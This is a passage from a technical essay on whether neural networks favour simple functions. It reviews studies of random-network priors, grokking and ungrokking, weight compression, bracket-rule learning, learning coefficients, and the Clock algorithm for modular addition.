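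Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions of the large-weight networks were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, which grows roughly as 2ᴷ with complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), a function of 40 bits is 2⁹⁰ times as probable as one of 140 bits, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of 140 bits. The more complex level is therefore about 1,000 times as likely overall.

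They used this reasoning to predict the complexity of trained solutions. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability in random networks by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data. A function that is wrong on 5% of all inputs, for example, has about a 4% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for several targets, with both small and large starting weights. They also found that larger networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 made more errors on new images when given larger starting weights or more layers, which is consistent with this.

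This is better evidence than a correlation, but the intervention changes more than simplicity. A chaotic network is more likely to give unrelated answers to similar inputs, so it also loses smoothness. Another of their tests suggests that simplicity matters in its own right. They took a learner that picks at random among all functions that fit the data, and excluded every function above a chosen level of Lempel-Ziv complexity. Its error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and rose steadily as they relaxed the limit. This learner has no weights or layers, so its improvement can't come from a property of neural networks. However, the target was simple by the same measure that set the limit, so the test doesn't show that Lempel-Ziv complexity is the measure that matters for networks.

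### Which kind of simplicity?

Many functions that are simple in one sense are also simple in others, so it's hard to tell which sense random networks favour. They may favour lopsided functions, which give the same answer to nearly every input, rather than functions with short descriptions. The 2020 paper by Mingard and colleagues describes an earlier proof that, under mild assumptions, a perceptron with random weights and no constant term is equally likely to have any possible number of 1s in its truth table. With seven inputs there are 128 possibilities, from no 1s to 127. Only the function that always answers 0 has no 1s, so its probability is 1/128, while about 10³⁷ functions have 64 ones and share a total probability of 1/128.

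This is a huge bias towards a simple function, but the proof doesn't involve program length. Functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s have short descriptions, but so do many balanced functions, such as the one that outputs its last input. A sharper test would compare only functions with the same number of 1s in their outputs, because a preference for short descriptions as such should persist among them.

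Networks may instead favour functions with low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one input bit changes. Mingard and colleagues also cite a proof that random ReLU networks tend to compute such functions. Parity's output changes whenever one input bit changes, so random ReLU networks probably compute it very rarely, despite its short program. If so, sensitivity is a better predictor than K of which functions these networks compute.

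The strength of the preference also depends on the architecture. Adding layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions in very wide ReLU networks but weakens it in tanh networks in the chaotic regime. If the small-weight tanh network follows the formula for seven inputs, its most common function has a probability of about 1%. The simplest functions of the large-weight network have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is lower by a factor of nearly 2⁴⁰. Changing the starting weights alone therefore has about the same effect as 40 bits of program length, on a task where a typical function takes only 128 bits.

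A bias that can change this much isn't machine-independent in the sense of the invariance theorem. It depends on the scale of the weights and, like the local learning coefficient, on the architecture. Sterkenburg's objection to treating one compression routine as a measure of simplicity in general also applies here. The experiments support a more modest but still useful claim about the networks people happen to build, which is that several common architectures with ordinary starting weights favour functions that score as simple on several different measures.

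It is less clear how far this bias extends to the largest models. Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite work from 2022 that argues for a similar bias in transformers. But they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the one present at the start of training.

### Functions without learned features

All of these experiments count functions, and the image experiments identify a function only by the labels that a network gives to 50 or 100 test images. Like Bushnaq's volume, these counts combine all the algorithms that compute the same function, so they don't show how common each algorithm is.

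The comparison with Gaussian processes illustrates this limitation. A Gaussian process labels a new image using a fixed formula for its similarity to each training image. It has no hidden layers that learn features during training, yet it reproduces how often trained networks reach each function. Mingard and colleagues expect gradient descent to learn features as well, and think this helps explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets. Two networks could therefore match the same Gaussian process equally well while using different features and algorithms.

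## Does complexity fall when a network stops memorising and finds the rule?

The random-sampling experiments count how many weight settings give each function, but a training run moves through a series of settings and can change solutions on the way. In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues reported a case of this, known as grokking. A small network learned to answer all its training questions correctly but got most new questions wrong. This continued through a long stretch of further training, and then its accuracy on new questions rose to 100%.

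A standard task is addition on a clock with 113 hours, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network might train on a fifth of them. It seems to memorise those answers at first and later to find a rule that works for every question. Both solutions answer every training question correctly, so training accuracy can't explain why the network switches from memorised answers to the rule. If a preference for simplicity explains the switch, the rule should have a lower complexity score than the memorised answers.

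Written as a program, the rule is much shorter than a table of memorised answers. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a table of 2,554 answers takes about 17,400 bits. The rule `(a+b)%113` is nine characters, or 72 bits, which is shorter than a table of 11 answers. Real networks need far more than 11 examples before they learn the rule instead of memorising.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

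Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the switch to weight decay. They use "circuit" to mean any mechanism inside the network that turns a question into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The logits determine the probability the network gives each answer. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10 higher than that of each of the 112 wrong answers. The loss is then ln(1 + 112e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.005. If the lead grows to 12, the loss falls to about 0.0007. The network answers correctly in both cases, but training keeps widening the lead because that lowers the loss.

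Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. When a network contains both a table and a more efficient rule, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the rule and weakening the table. The long delay arises because the rule takes longer to learn.

Varma and colleagues used a toy simulation to test whether these ingredients are enough. It had two ready-made tables with adjustable strengths. Both were correct on the training questions, but only the "good" table was also correct on new questions. The simulation grokked when the good table had half the norm of the bad one and grew more slowly. When the good table had twice the norm, it never took over. When both grew at the same speed, the good table dominated from the start and there was no delay.

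The account also predicts when grokking shouldn't happen. A memorising circuit has to store every new training answer, so it needs a larger norm as the dataset grows, while a circuit that computes the rule does not. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, weight decay favours memorising. Changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't move this threshold, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

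### Tests of the critical dataset size

To compare efficiencies, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They got memorisers by training networks on random answers. To get networks that used the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95% of the logits' size came from the rule. The norm that memorisers needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples, while the norm for the rule stayed flat. But individual runs varied a lot, and the best memorisers were more efficient than some networks that used the rule.

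They then predicted that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. As far as they knew, nobody had reported this effect. To test for it, they trained networks on all 12,769 questions until every answer was right, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold, accuracy on the other questions fell to almost zero. The threshold was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay. The effect, which they call ungrokking, also appeared on other modular arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

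The theory allowed but did not require the two circuits to share the network near the critical dataset size, which would give middling accuracy. Of 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, at least six clearly ended in this state. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results, because the network had learned a perfect rule and lost it when trained on less data. Kolmogorov complexity (K) doesn't predict this well. In one set of runs, the training subsets ranged from 390 to 1,494 questions, and networks returned to memorising at the small end. But listing even 390 answers takes about 2,660 bits, far more than the 72-bit rule, so K still favours the rule. K would predict the return to memorising only on a machine where the rule takes thousands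 of bits, and nobody would have picked that machine before seeing the result. The weight norm does predict it, because it measures how large the weights must be to implement each solution in this particular architecture.

The threshold varied with the starting weights, which it wouldn't if it depended only on the efficiency of the two solutions, as the theory suggests. One run that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while runs that started from the rule kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

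### Compressing the weights during grokking

A small weight norm doesn't guarantee a short description, because small weights can still hold a lot of detail in their later digits. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore measured how far they could compress a network at each stage of training:

1. Split each weight matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size, and keep only the largest. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but ten of its pieces take only 6,400 numbers.
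2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Reject the result if it changes the training loss by more than a tolerance ε.
4. Compress what is left with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the size.
5. Repeat with other cut-offs and grid spacings to find the smallest file.

The file size is an upper bound on the K of a simplified network that performs about as well as the original. In the main experiments, the loss tolerance ε was 1. If the loss is an average over examples, as it usually is, a network that was nearly certain of the right answers could give them a probability of about 37% after simplification. This tolerance is loose, but the overall pattern was the same at other tolerances.

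One study trained small transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113, with six seeds per task. The networks' complexity rose while they memorised the training examples, then peaked and fell as they began to answer new questions correctly. Networks trained without a weight penalty stayed complex and never generalised.

This rise and fall in complexity is the clearest direct evidence that the rule is simpler inside the network as well as when written down, but detecting it requires a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks with weight decay. When they used bzip2 alone, the measured complexity barely changed during training.

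Even the smallest files were far longer than the rule. A standard theorem bounds a network's error on new data by its training error plus roughly √(K/2n), where n is the number of training examples. The addition networks trained on about 2,550 examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their error rate unless K is below roughly 5,100 bits. None of the files was that small. The measurements therefore show that a loose upper bound on K fell, but not how close it was to the true K before or after.

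### What other measures show

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues applied their version of block decomposition to a network that grokked arithmetic modulo 97. The network fitted the training data within a few epochs (passes through the data) and generalised after about 1,000. The estimated K of its weights stayed high until its error on new questions had disappeared, then kept falling. The estimate rose in an ordinary image classifier that started to overfit.

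The block decomposition score probably doesn't rise at first during memorisation because the random starting weights already score very high. The compression method, by contrast, can discard most of these weights without changing the loss much.

An earlier study, *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), used many more runs but didn't involve grokking. The researchers trained networks with two-valued weights to recognise handwritten digits, with 200 runs for each of five network sizes. Estimated K fell as the training loss fell, with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.81 for the smallest networks and about 0.91 for the largest. Entropy, which measures only how varied the blocks of weights are, correlated less strongly with the loss at every size.

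As a control, Sakabe and colleagues trained 200 mid-sized networks on random inputs with random labels, so there was no rule to find. Estimated K still fell with the loss, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for networks of the same size trained on digits. They emphasise that K lost its advantage over entropy in this control. The control also shows that estimated K can fall during pure memorisation, so a fall isn't a reliable sign that a network has found a rule.

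Measures based on volume can move in the opposite direction. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely a random draw of starting weights is to land near a trained network and behave almost exactly like it. They moved away from the trained weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the network's predictions changed by more than a small cutoff. They then raised each distance to the power of the number of weights and averaged the results to get the volume.

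That power makes the estimate very unstable. In their smallest network, with 4,810 weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another counts about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much, and random samples nearly always miss the longest directions. They reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but don't know how accurate the estimates are. For a language model with 31 million weights, they put the probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the weights at 32 bits each takes about a billion bits, so this is a poor description of the network in absolute terms.

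Comparisons between similar networks may still be informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume, which means a longer description. For much of training it had the larger volume, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary new images and on the separate set also diverged sharply. Both networks' volumes shrank during training, as did the language model's, so a network can learn to generalise without becoming simpler.

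| Study | Measure | When networks memorise or overfit | When networks learn to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues | Size of the compressed weights | Rises | Falls |
| Bakhtiarifard and colleagues | Estimated K of the rounded weights | Stays high in grokking, rises in overfitting | Falls |
| Sakabe and colleagues | Estimated K of two-valued weights | Falls | Falls |
| Scherlis and Belrose | Bits implied by the volume | Rises, eventually above the normal network | Rises |

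In studies that compared a memorising network with a generalising one at the end of training, the generalising network had the lower complexity score. Following a single network through training gives less consistent results.

### Forecasting the switch

A complexity score would be more useful if it changed before the network's accuracy did. The block-decomposition estimate fell only after the network had generalised, so it gives no advance warning. The compressed size was already falling from its peak when the network generalised, but its warning is limited because an observer can interpret the curve only after the peak has passed.

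The weight norm changes earliest. In one randomly chosen run, Varma and colleagues found that it peaked by step 200, when the network had memorised the training data. By step 1,500, according to a rough measure, the rule was contributing more than the table to the right answers. The error on new questions didn't start to fall until about step 3,500, more than 3,000 steps after the norm peaked. But the memorising circuit was also getting stronger early in the norm's decline, possibly because training was removing useless weights, so a falling norm doesn't show that the network will learn a rule.

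The critical dataset size is closer to a real forecast, because Varma and colleagues used it to predict ungrokking before they saw it. They predicted that a threshold exists and that weight decay doesn't move it, but not when a particular run will switch. The time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and efficiency alone doesn't explain why. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes a simplified model in which a trade-off between fit and complexity produces a sharp switch, but presents it as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof about gradient descent.

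### How much the penalty builds in

Weight decay shrinks weights by design, so a falling norm isn't evidence that networks prefer simplicity in general. The efficiency measurements matter because weight decay doesn't guarantee that the rule needs a smaller norm than the memorised table.

The compression results are harder to separate from the training method. DeMoss and colleagues used weight decay, added noise to the weights and penalised the number of important pieces in each matrix. Their compressor saves space by discarding the unimportant pieces, so the final score is low partly because training reduced something close to what the score measures. Weight decay alone also produced grokking on all four tasks, although the final networks were more complex than those trained with the full method. The networks with no penalty differed from the others in both complexity and generalisation,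 but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same dependence on a penalty in much simpler models. One was a linear model with one useful input, three misleading ones and two training examples. It started with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. It fitted the training data quickly and did well on new data much later, but only with weight decay. Gaussian processes also grokked, but not when the complexity penalty was removed.

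One proposed explanation is that grokking happens when complex solutions with low error are easy to reach from the starting point, simple ones are hard to reach, and a penalty on complexity slowly pushes the model towards the simple ones. A Gaussian process with only two adjustable settings allowed the whole landscape to be mapped. Of three starting points, only the one near a complex solution with low error led to grokking. In a neural network, adding random bits to the inputs created more ways to fit the data by accident, and the delay before the network generalised grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits added.

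The linear model also shows that a model may grok just by correcting bad starting weights, without discovering an algorithm. A long delay before generalisation is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a network has replaced a lookup table with a rule.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, but more slowly, and grokking is often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent is itself slightly biased towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why weaker weight decay delays grokking but doesn't always prevent it, though they haven't tested the idea.

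Other explanations don't involve a penalty. According to Miller and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2023) attribute such cases to a change in how the network learns. It first fits the data using features that stay close to their random starting values, and only later learns features suited to the task. Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that a similar change can cause grokking under idealised conditions with a little weight decay. Levi and colleagues (2023) proved that a large gap between training and validation accuracy can arise even in a linear model that learns to copy another linear model, where there is no table to replace.

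Networks that grok without any penalty offer a cleaner test of the simplicity explanation. If their compressed size also fell when they grokked, weight decay couldn't be the cause. If it stayed the same, the fall seen in other experiments would look more like a side effect of the penalty.

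## When two rules fit the training data, does complexity predict which one is learned?

In grokking, the alternatives are a short rule and a table of memorised answers, and nearly any complexity measure ranks the rule as simpler once the table is long enough. When two short rules both fit the training data, predicting which one a network will learn is harder. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets that fit two such rules.

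### Two rules for brackets

Each network read a string of up to 40 round brackets and answered true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

- Counting: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: the string has equal numbers of both, and at no point from left to right do the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Counting | Nesting | Where it appeared |
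|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `(()(((` | False | False | Training |
| `))((` | True | False | Test only |

Every nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so no string can be true under the nesting rule and false under the counting rule. Li and colleagues used 200,000 different training strings, half of them true under both rules and half false under both. They kept strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of brackets but aren't nested, out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test. The test score is the share of these that a network calls false, so 0% means the network counts brackets and 100% means it checks nesting.

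The rules disagree on these strings, so they are different functions, not just different algorithms for the same function. This makes the task a fairer test of Kolmogorov complexity (K) than clock addition was, because a measure defined on functions can at least rank the two rules.

### What code length predicts

A program for the counting rule can add 1 for each opening bracket, subtract 1 for each closing one, and check that the total is 0 at the end. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which constructs a transformer that recognises nested strings, splits nesting into this check and a second one, that the total never falls below 0. Because a program for nesting has to make this extra check, the counting rule is shorter in most programming languages, and a universal prior based on such a language would favour it.

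Another standard notation reverses the order. A grammar describes a set of strings with rules for replacing a symbol S. We start with a single S and make replacements until no S is left.

- Nesting: replace S with (S)S or with nothing.
- Counting: replace S with (S)S, with )S(S or with nothing.

Here, the counting rule needs the extra option. The two rules' descriptions differ in length by only a few symbols in either notation, far less than the length of an interpreter, so the invariance theorem can't determine which rule is simpler.

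Code length inside a network can also be counterintuitive. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lengths of some hand-built networks that predict the next symbol in a string. The network for strings of a's followed by equally many b's takes 274 bits, nearly twice the 148 bits needed for nested brackets.

Still, most programmers would expect counting to be the shorter program, and it's fair to test the simplicity explanation against that expectation. If training favours programs that are short in any ordinary programming language, most of the networks should learn to count.

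### What the networks learned

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay (none, weak or strong). An attention head is a part of a layer that gathers information from other positions in the string. They trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds they had trained on.

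| Layers | Networks | Count exactly (score of 0%) | Close to nesting (90% or more) | Go by the first bracket (about 55%) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 72 |

Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers to the test strings and found clusters around counting and nesting. They conclude that networks follow rules in an all-or-nothing way. This conclusion fits the one-layer networks well but seems too strong for the deeper ones, most of which fall into the "others" column. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string, as the nesting rule requires.

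The prediction that networks learn the counting rule does well for one-layer networks and badly for two-layer networks. Only 2% of the two-layer networks scored below 20%, and most leaned towards the nesting rule. Scores varied greatly among the three-layer networks, with 20 of the 90 below 10%.

Weight decay sharpened the contrast. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned counting, while all 30 two-layer networks with strong weight decay learned nesting. In three-layer networks, weight decay increased the preference for counting. The data and the two rules were the same throughout, so no complexity score that ignores the architecture can predict these results, whichever programming language it uses. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simpler depends on the training settings.

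The difference between one layer and two probably comes from how much computation each rule requires. A single round of attention can compare the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. To check nesting, a transformer can use one round to find the running total at each position and another to look for a negative total. In the trained networks, attention heads that tracked negative totals never appeared in the first layer. This explains why one-layer networks don't learn nesting, but not why two-layer networks tend to learn it when they could also learn to count.

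The false training strings may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues generated them by choosing each bracket at random and discarding strings with equal counts. In a string of 20 brackets, close to the average length, about 81% of such strings have a negative running total somewhere. A network that checked only for negative totals would therefore be right on about 90% of the training strings of that length, and would already reject every test string. It could then correct the remaining errors by also checking that the counts are equal, which would give it the nesting rule.

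*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) argues that it is hard to choose incorrectly nested strings that rule out shortcuts, so it trains networks only on correctly nested strings, to predict which symbols may come next. In experiments that do use incorrectly nested strings, the share of networks that learn each rule may therefore depend heavily on which ones the experimenter chose.

### Other architectures and other seeds

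Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. An LSTM needs only one number in memory to count. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) sets an LSTM's weights by hand so that this number holds the running difference between the counts of two symbols. Although an LSTM can count this simply, every one that Li and colleagues trained scored above 60% on the test strings, so all of them were closer to nesting than to counting.

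The number of heads had no significant effect, but changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could shift the score by more than 90 percentage points. Complexity can't explain such a difference, since both runs have the same rules, data and architecture.

A second experiment shows the same effect of chance in English. The task was to turn a statement into a question, either by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the same question for "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", but for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues analysed 79 transformers that differed essentially only in their seeds. All were perfect on sentences where the rules agree, but on sentences where the rules disagree, they split into two clusters,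 one for each rule.

### One rule, several mechanisms

The test strings show what function a network computes, but not which algorithm it uses. Li and colleagues therefore looked in the bracket networks for heads whose attention at the end of the string separated positions with a negative running total from the rest. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the test strings. But 32% of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

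They then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. The score fell in networks whose heads picked out the negative positions in the test strings, as expected if those heads checked nesting. The score rose in networks with a second type of head, which switched between negative and other positions depending on how the string ended. This second type was just as good a sign that a network had learned nesting, but it interfered with the rule. Networks that follow the same rule can therefore rely on different internal parts, so even a correct prediction of the rule would not identify the algorithm.

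The attention patterns also provide a baseline for judging complexity measures. Li and colleagues tested how well a network's settings and its attention heads predict whether it follows the nesting rule. Given one random network that follows the rule and one that doesn't, a predictor using depth, number of heads and weight decay ranked them correctly 95% of the time, compared with 85% for one using the attention heads. For combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, these figures fell to 54%, about the level of guessing, for the settings and 73% for the attention heads. A complexity score would be most useful for these new combinations, where past results with the same settings are not available.

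### What the learning coefficient predicts

The local learning coefficient, λ, depends on the architecture, so it could in principle rank the rules differently for one layer and two. The free energy formula turns it into a prediction. After n examples, a Bayesian learner's odds between two solutions A and B are roughly

ln(odds of A over B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n,

where L is the average loss. If the losses are equal, the first term disappears and the learner favours the solution with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, apply this principle to the two bracket rules.

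The result is in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm, so each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose B's coefficient is higher by 5, but its loss is lower by 0.0001 per example.

| Examples | Advantage of A from its lower coefficient | Advantage of B from its lower loss | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 nats | 0.1 nats | A |
| 200,000 | 61 nats | 20 nats | A |
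| 1,000,000 | 69 nats | 100 nats | B |

At a million examples, the coefficient alone would make A more probable by a factor of 10³⁰, but the loss gap of 0.0001 outweighs it. That gap is about the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 99.99% and 99.98%. Two networks with perfect accuracy can easily differ by that much, so equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the coefficient determines which one is more probable.

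The bracket networks trained on 200,000 different strings, each shown five times, for a total of one million. Repeats add no independent evidence, so the middle row is the better one to use. Using the bottom row would reverse the prediction.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that when two solutions have the same minimum loss, the trade-off is between the coefficient and the smaller terms that the formula leaves out. A coefficient gap of 0.5 gives the solution with the lower coefficient an advantage of only about 7 nats at a million examples. If the smaller terms favoured the other solution by 10 nats, it would take about 485 million examples for the lower coefficient to outweigh them.

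The formula also usually predicts that nearly all networks will learn the same rule, but trained networks often split between the two. With 200,000 examples, a two-to-one split corresponds to a difference of 0.7 nats, or a coefficient gap of less than 0.06 if nothing else differs. The formula could explain mixed results directly only if its terms cancelled almost exactly in every setting where both rules appear. It seems more likely that many runs stay near whichever rule they reach first. In that case, the coefficient might still influence how often runs reach each rule, but the formula would not predict what proportion of runs learn each one.

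### Changing the coefficient by changing the data

Wang and Murfet tested whether a change in the coefficients shifts the shares in the predicted direction. Changing the mix of training strings can change the coefficient of each rule, even if both rules still label every string correctly. They chose which strings to add as follows:

1. Take 30 of the bracket networks trained by Li and colleagues, with scores ranging from nearly 0% to about 91%.
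2. For each of 1,024 training strings, estimate how each network's coefficient would change if that string had slightly more weight in the data. This number is called the string's susceptibility. The estimate comes from disturbing the weights with noise and recording how the string's loss varies together with the average loss.
3. Average the susceptibilities over the three networks closest to nesting, and separately over the three closest to counting.
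4. Find the strings for which the two averages differ most.

The strings that most raised the coefficient of nesting relative to counting were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Wang and Murfet call these "almost nested". The "almost equal" strings at the other extreme, such as `))(())`, have bracket counts that differ by two and a running total that is mostly negative. All of these strings are false under both rules, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule to learn.

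They made one new dataset by replacing 36,600 of the 100,000 false strings with almost-nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. They then trained 100 new three-layer networks on each new dataset and another 100 on the original data.

| Training data | Estimated coefficients, compared with the original data | Average test score |
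|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | Much higher for nesting, nearly unchanged for counting | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | Lower for both rules, especially nesting | 49.7% |

With more almost-nested strings in the training data, all 100 networks learned to count. More almost-equal strings moved the networks towards nesting, though less strongly. Wang and Murfet had chosen the almost-equal strings to make counting more complex, but these strings made nesting simpler instead. The researchers suggest that the method did not predict this because it assumes very small changes to the data, and these changes were large. They also think the almost-nested strings had the bigger effect because such strings are rarer in the original data. About 500 of every 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal.

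This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experiment used the coefficient to choose the data, and the results of new runs then shifted in the predicted direction. However, the coefficient predicted only the direction of the change. The method also needs trained examples of both rules first, and the experiment doesn't show that the coefficients predict the original split.

The loss may also have changed along with the coefficient. The networks closest to nesting rejected only about 91% of the test strings, so they had learned the rule only approximately. Almost-nested strings have a negative running total only at the last two brackets, which an approximate check could easily miss. If a nesting network's loss were 0.01 higher on each of the 36,600 added strings, its total loss would rise by 366 nats, equivalent to a coefficient gap of 30. Gradient descent might then avoid nesting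 simply because nesting networks fit the added strings slightly worse during training. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add other strings that make nesting equally error-prone but leave its coefficient unchanged.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The prediction also assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, not a theorem, and cite Mingard and colleagues' comparison of training with Bayesian sampling. The agreement in that comparison was too loose to predict how runs would split between two rules.

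*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), a mathematical study of noisy descent, finds little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer solutions with low coefficients, but notes growing experimental evidence that they do. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) suggests that mathematicians study which algorithm training selects when many fit the data. The bracket results add to the experimental evidence, but they come from one task and one family of small transformers.

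### How the amount of data changes the choice

When the candidate rules don't fit equally well, which one is learned should depend on the amount of data. The free energy formula implies this, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends it to networks that learn by trial and error. These networks should start with simple strategies that miss out on a lot of reward and move in stages to complex ones that miss out on less.

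Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make a similar prediction from description length. If a model takes C bits to describe and spends D bits per label on its errors, the total for N examples is C + ND. A simple model A gives way to a complex but more accurate model B when

N = (C_B − C_A) / (D_A − D_B).

One experiment tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's colour matched the right answer 75% of the time, while its shape always determined the answer. Encoding the labels takes about 0.81 bits each if only the colour is known, and none if the shape is known. If a model of the shapes took 2,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule, a network should switch from colour to shape at about 2,500 training images, because beyond that point using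 shape makes the total description shorter.

In another version, Marty and colleagues changed 15% of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 85% of the time. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed which colour went with which label. A network that had memorised 100 such patterns could combine them with the colour and always be right. The networks relied on shape at moderate amounts of data and switched to this shortcut when there was more, because the gain in accuracy then outweighed the added complexity of learning the patterns. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

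These predictions are numerical, so they are more informative than a general preference for simplicity. But the measure of complexity is far from machine-independent. To estimate C for a feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features, trained the same type of network on increasing amounts of data, and added up the extra bits due to its errors before it had learned the feature. A feature therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples.

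The experimenters measured each feature separately before predicting which one the network would use when several were available, so the prediction isn't circular. However, the complexity measure here is nearly the same as learning speed, which is one of the rival predictors it has to beat. The results support learning speed as a predictor at least as much as they support compression. They also come from one small type of network and from features that the experimenters could separate cleanly.

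D is zero for both bracket rules, so only the difference in C matters, and adding more training strings of the same kinds should never cause a switch. Li and colleagues found that networks usually settled on counting sooner than on nesting, which suggests that counting has the lower C. That agrees with the one-layer results but not with the preference for nesting in two-layer networks. The comparison is rough because those networks trained on data that fitted both rules. To measure C properly, one would label strings such as `))((` according to each rule in turn and record how many examples each architecture needs to learn that rule. If two-layer networks learned nesting from fewer examples than counting, and one-layer networks did the reverse, the compression account would explain the results that code length in a programming language predicts incorrectly.

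## Do separately trained networks learn one algorithm for modular addition?

The two bracket rules are different functions, but all networks that master modular addition compute the same function. They can differ only in the algorithm they use, so only a complexity measure defined on programs or weights could predict which algorithm a network learns.

Most of the experiments use a clock with 59 hours, which has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The networks usually begin with an embedding, a table with a list of adjustable numbers for each hour. Training often arranges the hours in this table around one or more circles. A circle's frequency f is the number of full turns made in going through all 59 hours, so each one-hour step covers f/59 of a turn. Frequencies f and 59 − f trace the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 29 distinct frequencies.

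### The Clock algorithm

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how small transformers that had grokked this task add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method the Clock and break it into three steps. If w is the angle covered by one hour, the network does the following:

1. It places a and b on the circle, at the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
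2. It multiplies these coordinates to get the point at the summed angle, using cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

In step 2, the network must multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by weights computed from the input.

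### The Pizza algorithm

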